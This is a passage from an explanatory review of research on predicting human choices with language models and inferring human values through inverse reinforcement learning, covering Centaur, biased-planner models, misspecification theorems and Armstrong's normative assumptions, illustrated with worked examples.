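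Three control experiments tested whether the model's explanations depend on the data. Zhu and colleagues first replaced the human choices with those of an imaginary population that always takes the higher expected value. Expected value then dominated the reasoning, although risk aversion still came up occasionally. When the choices were random, the model predicted 50% every time and its reasoning became gibberish. In the last control, the population followed a mechanism with no goal, preferring whichever gamble had fewer possible outcomes, whatever the payoffs. The model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly, with a reward of about 0.97 out of 1, but complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the thoughts in its written reasoning. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, which still asked about human choices. Even so, a model can predict a goal-free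 rule very well while mostly writing about other things, so what it writes about real people is weak evidence of the rule they follow.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that training of this kind may only bring out theories the model already learned from text. A language model trained before Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory would probably not have discovered it through reinforcement learning on gambles. A shorter description of people that nobody has yet written down would be just as hard to find this way.

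### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, the broadest trained model of human behaviour so far. Centaur is the language model Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text. Training adjusted a set of added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of Llama's own, to predict each response from everything before it in the session.

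Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people who were not in its training data, then on experiments increasingly unlike those in it. The table shows their results converted to bits per response, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
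| A familiar task with a third option | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 2.38 | 2.77 | none available |

Centaur also behaved plausibly when given its own earlier answers instead of a person's. In a task that distinguishes using stored values from planning, some of its simulated participants used stored values, some planned and some did both, as real people do. It predicted people with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent with only 35%.

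Centaur predicts people's choices better than the psychologists' models do, but on a rough count it gives a much longer description overall. Its better predictions save about 0.19 bits per choice, or two million bits over the whole dataset. Its added parameters alone take about 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each, more than 800 times what they save, and that leaves out the 70 billion parameters of Llama. The count is rough because there are shorter ways to encode a network than listing its parameters.

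Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to look for a better formula. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated as good or bad. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule, so the researchers looked at the cases where the rule failed and replaced it with a weighted average of two heuristics, one that counts all experts equally and one that gives each expert half the weight of the one before. The new formula predicted the choices as well as Centaur, and they concluded that people combine heuristics instead of adding up weighted ratings.

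The distinction may be only verbal, as it was for the program that could imitate both Take the Best and equal weighting. If the average applies to the scores, mixing the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, ½, ¼, ⅛) in equal parts gives (1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625), so the result is still a weighted sum of the ratings.

### Does Centaur model cognition?

Critics have mainly objected to treating Centaur as a step towards a theory of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Pirolli and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur leads away from such a theory, towards a model of "behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns about treating Centaur's ability to reproduce behaviour as a sign that its mechanisms resemble those of human thought.

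Two pairs of researchers have also criticized Centaur on experimental grounds. Someone who has pressed the left key nine times out of ten will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without information about what the key does. Xie and Zhu reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they cut the prompt down to a person's past choices, and Liu and Ding found the same after removing the instructions. Each pair looked at only four experiments.

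Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated the test more widely. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the prompt in 27 experiments with eight of the models. For each condition they calculated the share of the learned information that remained,

R = (ln k − loss after removal) / (ln k − original loss),

where k is the number of possible responses and ln k is the loss from guessing. With two options, guessing costs 0.69. If the full prompt brings the loss down to 0.44 and removing the instructions raises it to 0.48, R is 0.84.

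| What the prompt contains | Average R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices, with placeholders for what people saw and were told | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

A negative score means the predictions were worse than guessing. The models therefore needed more than past choices, and depended on what participants saw and the feedback they got. Part of the drop in score may have occurred because the stripped prompts looked nothing like those in training. But a second test avoided this problem by shuffling only the order of earlier trials. Shuffling hardly changed the predictions in a task where the order carries no information, but it did change them in one where each question depended on the previous answer.

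This answers the criticism that such models only copy recent choices, but not the criticism that they explain nothing. Oh and Gobet agree with the second criticism, writing that the models "commit to no mechanism", and recommend using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all. Using the feedback also fits both kinds of description, because someone who wants points would use it, and so would a rule that repeats whichever choice earned points last time.

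How well this training carries over to new experiments may be more informative. On familiar experiments, models with as few as 600 million parameters could match a reproduction of Centaur. On 18 unfamiliar ones, only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best language model that had no such training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* does report that Centaur improves on Llama in new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations. If training had found one compact principle behind human choice, even the small models should have applied it to new experiments. They seem to have learned something more like a long list of effects, each tied to a kind of experiment, although the training method could also explain the poor transfer.

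### A network that learned only arithmetic

A large language model's training text includes psychology textbooks and many conversations, so it is hard to tell where the model gets its picture of people. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) avoided this problem in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* by training a network of about ten million parameters only on a million equations of the kind used to calculate expected values, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. In the main version of the training data, probabilities and amounts appeared about as often as they do in everyday life, so small amounts of money were much more common than large ones.

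The researchers then fed the network gambles written as sums, recorded its internal activity, and fitted a simple regression from that activity to people's choices. This measures the structure the network learned in training rather than its outputs.

| Basis for predicting choices13k | Variation in people's choices explained |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 31.6% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Untrained network | 21.0% |
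| Network trained on sums with half the signs wrong | 61.4% |
| Network trained on correct sums | 70.8% |
| Internal activity of LLaMA-3-70B, given text | 66.2% |
| Network trained directly on human choices | 82.7% |

The same network predicted choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. When the researchers reduced its activity for single numbers to one dimension, they got curves like those in human data. Equal steps in money made less difference as amounts grew, losses counted for more than gains, and probabilities near 0.5 looked more alike than those near 0 or 1. The fitted curve for probabilities had a parameter of 0.58, compared with 0.61 in a classic human study. Loss aversion was weaker, at 1.4 compared with about 2.25.

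So some biases that look separate could come from approximate arithmetic on the numbers people usually encounter. That would shorten the description of people considerably by replacing several effects with one cause, which is also the aim of resource rationality. The comparison somewhat favors the network, though, because the regression uses three sets of 320 numbers from the network and adjusts their weights to fit human choices, whereas prospect theory has only a few parameters to adjust. The researchers did correct for the number of weights and check the result on held-out data.

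The network also has no goal. It calculates what a gamble is worth, but nothing in its training makes larger values better than smaller ones. The preference for larger values comes from the regression, which learned it from people. Flipping the signs of the regression weights would make the same network describe someone who tries to lose money.

### Is there a goal inside the network?

To support an agent description in the structural sense, researchers would have to find some part of a network that represents what a person wants, separately from how the person pursues it. Changing that part should change the predicted choices in many situations while leaving the person's biases alone. None of the studies of trained models above reports such a test. Binz and colleagues left probing Centaur's internal workings to future studies, and a year later Oh and Gobet still called it an open question.

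In the nearest result, Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people doing a planning task. It predicted them better than Llama's did, although Centaur wasn't trained on brain data. This shows that Centaur and the brain represent something in common. It could be the person's goal, but it could equally be the last payoff, the likely next key press or how hard the choice is.

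There is also reason to doubt that training on Psych-101 would produce a separate variable for a person's goal. A stored goal saves space only if it helps to predict many different choices by the same person. As Oh and Gobet note, nobody in Psych-101 appears in more than one experiment. A network trained on it never sees the same person choose a gamble, a bar and a train home, and in many of the tasks everybody is after the same points. Predicting a participant's next key press therefore doesn't require knowing their wider goals. Adding personal details doesn't make up for the missing data. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, telling models a participant's age, nationality, education and so on changed the fit by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

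Even data on whole lives might not be enough. In Shah's simulated grid worlds, a planner and a reward function produced the behaviour, but an ordinary network learned arbitrary rewards until the researchers added information.

### The language of belief and desire

When a language model does describe someone in terms of goals, the reason could be its training text, in which people constantly explain each other by what they want and believe. A language model is also a code for text, in which likelier phrases take fewer bits. If a model gives "she wanted to fit in" a probability of one in a thousand after "Nora had a third drink because", that explanation takes about 10 bits, while a formula for the effect of friends' drinking might take several hundred. But the phrase takes few bits because people write it often, and, like "she wants to win", it predicts little without further knowledge about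 people.

This probably affects the stated accounts most. It may also affect the program searches, although at least the one for rock-paper-scissors began from a program that contained no values or beliefs.

Everyday language seems a less likely source of the lean towards expected value, since people rarely explain a friend's choice by multiplying payoffs by probabilities. Base models, which have learned only from text, predict people better than the versions with further training, and Ge and colleagues traced the difference in how models gamble mainly to training in mathematics. Liu and colleagues suggested that writers and editors remove mistakes from published text, so models trained on it represent people as more consistent than they are. The results for base models count against such editing as the main cause, but don't rule it out.

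The arithmetic network shows that human-like curves for money and probability can arise without training on words about wants or beliefs, but not how much those words contribute to a model trained on them. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths recommend measuring this by removing parts of the training data and retraining, as they did with their arithmetic data. That would be difficult for everyday talk about motives, because it appears in almost everything people write.

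## What goes wrong when values are inferred by treating people as imperfect agents?

A network can predict people's choices without representing what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming from the start that a person has a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. But if the researcher chooses the wrong planner, the inferred reward function may be wrong too, even when the two together fit the behaviour perfectly.

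The usual choice of planner is noisy rationality. If R(a) is the reward of action a, the person takes it with probability

P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a)),

where β sets how reliably they choose well. With two options, the difference in reward follows from how often the person picks each one:

R(three drinks) − R(one drink) = (1/β) ln[P(three) / P(one)].

Suppose Nora has three drinks on 80% of her evenings with friends and one drink on the rest. With β = 1, three drinks have an advantage of ln 4, or about 1.39, so an assistant would conclude that she prefers them.

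Now suppose that drinking friends tempt her, and that temptation affects what she does without being part of what she values. The planner becomes

P(a) ∝ exp(β(R(a) + T(a))),

where the temptation, T, is 2 for three drinks and 0 for one. The total advantage must still be 1.39 to fit the data, so the difference in reward is 1.39 − 2, or −0.61. The same evenings now imply that Nora would rather have one drink. Both models predict three drinks on 80% of evenings, so watching more of these evenings would not favour either.

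| β | Advantage of three drinks, no temptation | Advantage of three drinks, temptation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.39 | −0.61 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −1.31 |

A wrong value of β changes only the size of the advantage when the model leaves out temptation. It can also change the sign when the model includes temptation, because the same 80% implies a larger total advantage when choices are noisier.

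The temptation term is a small example of the error model that Christiano considered the main difficulty. Its value of 2 has to be set using something other than Nora's choices on these evenings. For instance, she might buy a non-refundable ticket for an early train home before she goes out, which would suggest that she expects to be tempted and wants to resist.

### Writing known biases into the planner

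*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents planners that can have false beliefs and give in to temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient the person is.

Suppose a vegetarian café is four steps away and a donut shop is three steps away on the same road. With k = 1 and invented rewards of 10 for the café and 6 for the donut shop, the café is worth 10/5 = 2 from the start and the donut shop 6/4 = 1.5, so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 and the café, now one step away, is worth only 10/2 = 5. A naive planner doesn't foresee this change and ends up eating a donut. A sophisticated planner foresees it and may take a longer route that avoids the shop.

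Evans and colleagues' program calculated the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise, given someone's path through a small grid. In one test, the person ate at the donut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred that they preferred donuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

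The program could also infer false beliefs. Someone who passes a closed noodle shop and ends up at the café may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The program therefore gave a strong liking for noodles a high probability only if the person probably believed the shop was open.

No real person took these walks, so Evans and colleagues compared the program's answers with human judgements rather than with true preferences. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. That is close to the program's 59%, but it is also close to an even split. In another experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the person liked the café, then gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or avoided it.

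In a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans applied the same idea to procrastination. Someone has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Finishing early is slightly better, so a fully rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all. After six days of waiting, a method that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to finishing mattering less to the person than avoiding the work. When the person finally did the task, the method treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it started. A method that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

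A simulation in Peysakhovich's *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2019) produced a change of sign much like Nora's. The simulated person has an impulsive system that gives a donut a reward of 1 and a kale smoothie 0, and a deliberate system that gives the donut −1 and the smoothie 1. Overruling the impulsive system subtracts ψ from the total for each unit of reward that system loses. The smoothie is worth 1 − ψ overall and the donut −1, so the person eats the donut when both are available and ψ is above 2.

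Peysakhovich set ψ to 5 and let the person walk around a grid containing both snacks. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred that the person liked donuts, even though it was given plenty of data and the true discount rates. An assistant using this result would offer a donut when the person would be better off with nothing. The correct two-system model attributed the liking for donuts only to the impulsive system.

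But the two-system model had two versions, which differed in whether the impulsive system foresaw that the deliberate one would overrule it later. When Peysakhovich fitted each version to data from the other, one got the order of preferences right and the other made the same kind of mistake as the standard method. Peysakhovich also had to assume that the deliberate system's reward is the person's true one. This normative assumption is plausible for someone on a diet, but less so for Nora, whose enjoyment of her friends' company may be as impulsive as her third drink.

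Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A method that looks for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

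A wrong model can also make people look biased when they aren't. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) examined positivity bias (learning more from good news than from bad) and confirmation bias, both of which researchers often report in human learning. They usually measure these biases by fitting a model whose learning rates stay constant. The paper fitted this model to simulated learners who used Bayes' rule correctly, and still found both biases. A Bayesian learner's estimates move less as evidence accumulates, and fitting constant learning rates can make this slowdown look like bias. An assistant that relied on such a model would correct people for errors they hadn't made.

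### Learning the biases from data

Shah and his colleagues used grid-world experiments, which he later described to Filan, to test whether a neural network could learn the biases without anyone having to list them. The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind of person planned optimally, and two were the naive and sophisticated planners that Evans and colleagues had used. The others either looked only a few steps ahead or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind also had a noisy version.

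The two versions with added information each used 8,000 demonstrations. In one, the network learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other, the network saw no true rewards and started from optimal planning.

The researchers scored each method by the percentage of the maximum true reward that a machine would earn if it planned for the inferred rewards. The table averages these scores over the six kinds of people.

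| Planner used to infer rewards | People without noise | Noisy people |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, assumes near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% |
| Network, assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, starts from optimal planning and adjusts | 87% | 86% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases helped much less than using a network as the planner hurt. The first two rows show the effect of using the network. Both methods assume that people plan well, but the network only approximates the planning calculation, and its errors carry over into the rewards it infers. For people without noise, this lowered the score from 96% to 87%, and learning the biases did not make up the difference. The exact planner was slightly wrong about five of the six kinds of people,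 but it still did better than the learned planners.

With noisy people, however, the learned planners did far better. The exact planner scored only about 9% on two of the six kinds of noisy people, presumably because it treated random steps as deliberate. A simple planner with the wrong biases can therefore beat a learned one, but only if its assumptions are close enough to how people behave.

Both learned planners also relied on the assumption that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues called this assumption strong, because people may have different habits of thought for different kinds of task.

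Later researchers have made the planners more realistic. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates from people's actions how their attention is biased. Schwarzer and colleagues instead use a network that has no explicit planner and learns from behaviour paired with known rewards.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, model people as looking further ahead in some situations than in others. Their system learns a single reward function and several policies that look different numbers of steps ahead. Another network sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation. They applied the system to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. It correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in the first task and 71.8% in the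 second, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that always looks ahead without limit.

These gains in prediction don't show that the inferred reward is any closer to what the participants wanted. Kim and colleagues report that their reward function was consistent with the one the standard method learned, so the improvement seems to have come mostly from the planner. Estimates of how far ahead people looked also correlated with their self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests the planner captured something real about them.

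*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains why it is hard to test inferred rewards on real people. Researchers would need to compare them with each participant's true reward function, which they could learn only from what people do or say. Interpreting that evidence again requires assumptions about people's biases. Simulations avoid this problem because researchers choose the rewards themselves.

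### Wrong about beliefs, options or plans

A method can have the right list of biases and still fail because it is wrong about the person's circumstances. Steinhardt and Evans described three ways this can happen.

A method can infer the wrong values when a person knows more or less than it assumes. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a method that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, the method may infer that they like resetting them.

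The method may also be wrong about which actions are possible. If it treats an action as possible when the person couldn't have taken it, it may infer that they strongly prefer not to. Suppose an assistant wrongly lists alcohol-free beer among the drinks sold at Nora's bar. After a hundred evenings without her ordering any, it will be confident that she dislikes it.

Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. If a model that includes the goal predicts only 98 correctly, choosing the more accurate model leads to the wrong values.

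Choosing the model with the shorter total description makes this worse. If the wrong model gives boring work a probability of 99% every day, recording all 100 days takes only about 8 bits, mostly for the last day. A perfect model of the plan can save at most these 8 bits, so it gives the shorter total description only if stating the goal and the plan takes fewer than 8 extra bits, about one character of text.

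Steinhardt and Evans considered an objection to this example. Someone working towards a goal does the work differently from someone who enjoys it, so a model that includes the goal should predict the details better. They called this reasonable but warned that in language modelling, models that treated text as a plain sequence of words had predicted it better than models built on grammatical structure. Knowing the goal might also help predict the person's behaviour in many other projects, but a method would need records of one person over a long time to use this. Internet companies have such records, though mostly of what people do online. These records might show that a student reads course notes every evening, but not that the student passes the exam and gets a job.

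Predicting behaviour better would not always reveal what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans imagined Bob, a smoker who would continue to smoke even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including many hypothetical ones. Most people would still hesitate to say that he values it, because of what they know about addiction rather than anything else he does. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no amount of observing his behaviour can replace this knowledge.

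### How small errors become large ones

No model of a person will be exactly right, so a method for inferring values is reliable only if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that this often can't be guaranteed.

In their setup, the person's true planner, g, turns the true reward function, R*, into the observed policy, π. The method assumes a different planner, f, and finds a reward function R_h that produces the same policy:

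f(R_h) = π = g(R*).

Skalse and Abate then asked how far R_h can be from R*. Their distance measure runs from 0, when the two functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in the reverse order. They call a distance of 0.5 very large.

| What the method gets wrong | Guarantee under noisy rationality |
|---|---|
| β, by any amount | Distance 0 |
| Discount factor, however slightly | None below 0.5 |
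| How actions lead to outcomes, however slightly | None below 0.5 |
| The observed policy, however slightly | None below 1 |

A small error in the discount factor can matter when a reward function contains large amounts that almost cancel out, because the error stops them from cancelling. Suppose an evening course would take Nora some effort this month and bring her a benefit of 1,000 next month, and she is equally likely to take it or not. If her discount factor is 0.95, she must value avoiding the effort at 950. A method that is given the benefit but uses a factor of 0.96 will infer a value of 960. This error of 10 is small compared with 1,000, but if her other choices, such as whether to have a third drink, involve differences of about 1, the error is larger than any of them.

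Small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward function for a similar reason. With β = 1, someone who prefers three drinks by 0.01 has three on 50.25% of evenings, and someone with the opposite preference has three on 49.75%. Telling these two people apart would take tens of thousands of evenings, yet their reward functions are as far apart as possible on Skalse and Abate's scale.

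In this example the mistake would hardly matter, because both people are nearly indifferent, but the scale ignores the size of a preference and compares only its direction. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) instead measured the plain numerical difference between reward functions. Skalse and Abate rejected that measure because the difference can be tiny even when two functions rank every policy in opposite orders.

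The theorems also describe the worst case over all reward functions. Real people's rewards may not contain huge amounts that nearly cancel, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such functions could avoid some of the negative results. Researchers would then have to be sure they hadn't ruled out the person's true reward function. Skalse and Abate recommend caution, but their results don't show that inference usually fails.

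Methods that assume people are noisily rational at least tolerate more errors than methods that assume they are perfectly rational. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a method that assumes optimal behaviour is not robust to any kind of misspecification. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that a wrong noise level only rescales the reward. The paper bounds the resulting shortfall by a term that grows with the square of the mismatch, so the term is a twenty-fifth as large for a 10% error as for a 50% error.

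These results cover the effects of a wrong value of β, but not the use of β to represent a bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving each judgement its own β, with a lower value where a cognitive bias is likely. The paper applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward function to people's comparisons of pairs of answers from a language model. A lower β gives a suspect judgement less weight, which is sensible if other judgements of the same thing are more reliable.

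Lowering β would not help with Nora's evenings alone because, unlike the temptation term, it can't reverse the inferred preference. A β of 0.1 would treat her choices as mostly noise, but she has three drinks 80% of the time, and such noisy choices would be that consistent only if her preference were very strong. The inferred advantage of three drinks would therefore rise from 1.39 to 13.9.

### What people's mistakes can reveal

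Christiano granted that these problems often matter less in narrow tasks such as driving. Skalse and Abate note that when the aim is only to imitate an expert, the inferred reward doesn't have to match what the expert wants. Inferring values is more demanding, but there is evidence that modelling people as imperfect agents can work for that too.

People seem to read each other as imperfect agents. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* by Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), participants watched a figure move through a maze to collect one of three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key worked only once. In one scene, the figure used a key on the first door on the way to the red gem, then found a second locked door and had no key left. Participants recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would never get there.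 At that moment, a model that assumed noisy rationality lowered the probability that the figure wanted the red gem and raised the probability that it wanted the yellow one, which needed no key.

In Alanqary and colleagues' own model, people plan only a few steps at a time and sometimes make a wrong move. Across 16 scenes, the model's guesses about a figure's goal correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 participants. Simpler models did slightly better when the figure had only taken a few false steps, but much worse when it had planned badly. Like Evans and colleagues' experiment, this one tested whether the model's guesses match people's, but here the figure had a definite goal, and participants earned more for guessing it correctly.

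Mistakes can even make someone's goals easier to infer. If Nora always chose the better option, her choices would reveal which option she preferred but not by how much. Because she sometimes chooses the other option, how often she chooses the better one indicates how much she prefers it. With β = 1, choosing it 80% of the time implies an advantage of 1.39, while 60% would imply 0.41.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect with systematic biases. They simulated people with biases such as overoptimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion, and measured how much a method that knew the exact bias could learn about their rewards. In small random environments, every bias except the one based on prospect theory had at least one setting that revealed more about the rewards than perfect rationality did.

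In one driving example, short-sighted drivers revealed more about what they valued than drivers who planned well. A driver who plans well merges into the next lane in much the same way whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver merges normally if speed matters little to them, but if it matters a lot, they try to overtake and go off the road. There were four possible reward functions, so there were two bits to learn. Watching the most short-sighted driver revealed about one bit, while watching the one who looked furthest ahead revealed almost nothing.

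This advantage depends on knowing the bias. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, assuming that people with systematic biases were noisily rational could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial beliefs. But assuming the right type of bias often did much better than assuming noisy rationality, even when the assumed strength was wrong. For short-sighted people, assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness also helped. These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which concern the worst case, because the simulations measured average performance.

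Watching someone learn can also reveal their preferences. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give an example with two buttons, each of which produces an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows that the buttons make no difference reveals nothing by pressing one. Someone who is still learning will tend to press the same button again if it gave them the fruit they like and switch if it didn't, so their second press is evidence of which fruit they prefer.

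In a larger grid world with 25 possible reward functions, assuming that such a learner's behaviour was fixed left the probability of the true function only slightly above its initial 4%. As with Chan and colleagues' biases, it was usually enough to model the person as learning, even if the details of how they learned were wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) continues this work with weaker assumptions about how the person learns.

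It can also help to choose evidence that a bias doesn't affect. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) points out that someone who misjudges the consequences of their actions will plan badly, but this error doesn't affect how they compare two outcomes that have already happened. If Nora underestimates how tired three drinks will make her, her choices on Friday reflect that mistake. By Sunday she has experienced the consequences, so she can say whether she preferred this weekend or the last one without predicting anything.

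## If people are modelled as mechanisms, where do their values come from?

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent description and refines its details. One could instead start with a mechanism description and then look for values in it. Suppose a complete mechanism description of Nora predicts that she will have three drinks on Friday, say on Saturday that she regrets the third, and have three again a week later. The description doesn't specify whether the third drink was a mistake or whether her regret is sincere.

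Describing the mechanism in more detail would not settle what a person values. Anyone can read the full program of Armstrong's button-pressing agent, yet at least three goals are consistent with it. Choosing between them requires information from outside the description, and the simplest candidate is a set of labels.

### Learning "want" from labelled examples

In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong argued that people can read each other's motives only because they share a specialised way of modelling one another, which he called an empathy module. Steven Byrnes, commenting as steve2152, replied that people can learn what "wanting" means without a special module, just as they learn what a doorknob is.

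Byrnes imagined a new factory worker following an experienced colleague. A few times a day she announces that the Big Machine is "flooping" and hits it. The worker gradually notices that flooping usually comes with a certain noise, a loose belt and a gear out of place, though none of these is always present. He ends up with a usable concept, but in some cases neither of them could say whether the machine is flooping.

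A computer could learn about wanting in the same way. It would first build a predictive model of people without labels. Someone would then give it examples of "wants to take a walk", "wants to braid their hair" and "wants to be accepted", and it would look for what they have in common. This doesn't involve fitting a planner and a reward function to anyone, so Byrnes saw no conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

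Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations that people put on agents. But their views were closer than this suggests. Armstrong thought aliens would misjudge human motives however much information they had, while Byrnes thought aliens could form a concept much like ours from ten labelled examples. The predictions differ because Byrnes's aliens are given labels, which come from people. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) also describes normative assumptions in this way, as the labelled data points that value learning needs.

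However, labels from clear cases don't determine how to label unclear ones. *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* gives the example of a neural network trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its output matches "cat" and "black" equally well, so the training pictures can't show which it has learned.

Wanting has the same problem. When a hungry person orders lunch, they choose it, enjoy it, say they want it and are glad of it afterwards. When a passing car soaks them, they do none of these things. Four yes-or-no features give 16 combinations, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules for what counts as wanting. However many clear cases like these someone labels, they settle only two of the combinations, so 16,384 rules still fit. Nora's third drink is a mixed case, because she chooses and enjoys it but isn't glad of it on Saturday. "Whatever she chooses" and "whatever she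 is glad of later" are both short rules that fit every clear case, but only the first counts the drink as something she wants.

Byrnes accepted that there would be edge cases, and noted that the more labels a machine has, the less the result depends on how it learns. With astronomically many, it could look up each answer without learning at all. But then somebody has to label Nora's third drink. His examples were also about motivation, and Nora is clearly motivated to order the drink. But an assistant needs to know which of her motives it should serve, and people who label examples are likely to disagree about that.

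Choosing who does the labelling is also a problem. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considered asking people about their values and training a machine to discount their lies, using a database of statements that people had labelled as lies or half-truths. This still relies on what people report, now about honesty as well as values. Someone who misleads others about their values can also mislead them about whether they are being honest, and if other people do the labelling, the labellers' biases become the standard. Nora, her friends and her doctor might all label her Fridays differently.

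Armstrong granted that a machine learns only from human answers of some sort, but thought some answers more useful than others. He would first teach the machine to recognise the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, and only then let it interpret what they say about their values. He suspected this would be more stable than letting the machine form its own categories, but he had not tested it.

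### What makes a bias a bias

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Since behaviour alone can't justify these judgements, Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share normative assumptions. Armstrong aims to extract these assumptions and give them to machines, which is why he calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" in *Figuring out what Alice wants*.

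People's values can be constructed from the passing judgements they make about themselves and others, such as "I'm irrational around them". *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* suggests that researchers could try to read these judgements directly from the brain, infer them from regret and surprise, or trust what people say in favourable conditions. For example, a sober, relaxed person confiding in a computer is more likely to be truthful than an insecure employee on stage in front of the whole office.

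*Three anchorings* shows that the assumptions have to distinguish biases from preferences. In its three imagined experiments, people offer different amounts for chocolates because of a number they have just considered, the seller's rudeness, and the taste, respectively. The three effects have the same form when described as behaviour, but Armstrong expected almost everyone to call the first a bias and the third a preference, and to argue about the second. In *Normative assumptions* he adds a version in which the seller insults or compliments the buyer and the exchange is broadcast to the world. He considers it perfectly rational to let that affect the price.

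He concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about what shouldn't matter. People aren't shocked if he prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because they accept that the time of day can matter.

One of Armstrong's readers proposed two tests for whether an effect is a bias. The first is whether the person would be happy to get rid of it if offered a safe way to do so. The second is whether it appears in many situations where the person has quite different goals.

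The second test resembles a simplicity prior applied to many tasks at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that describing how recent numbers affect Nora's offers adds 60 bits to her planner. Without this entry, the reward function for each product needs 10 extra bits to represent the same effect as a taste. The entry then shortens the total description once she has made offers for more than six products. The reader's measure was the simplicity of the reward function for the next, unseen task. The greedy pair does badly on this measure because it needs a new and complicated reward function for every task. The measure doesn't exclude the pair with both signs reversed, so the reader also suggested assuming that people are closer to rational than anti-rational on simple tasks.

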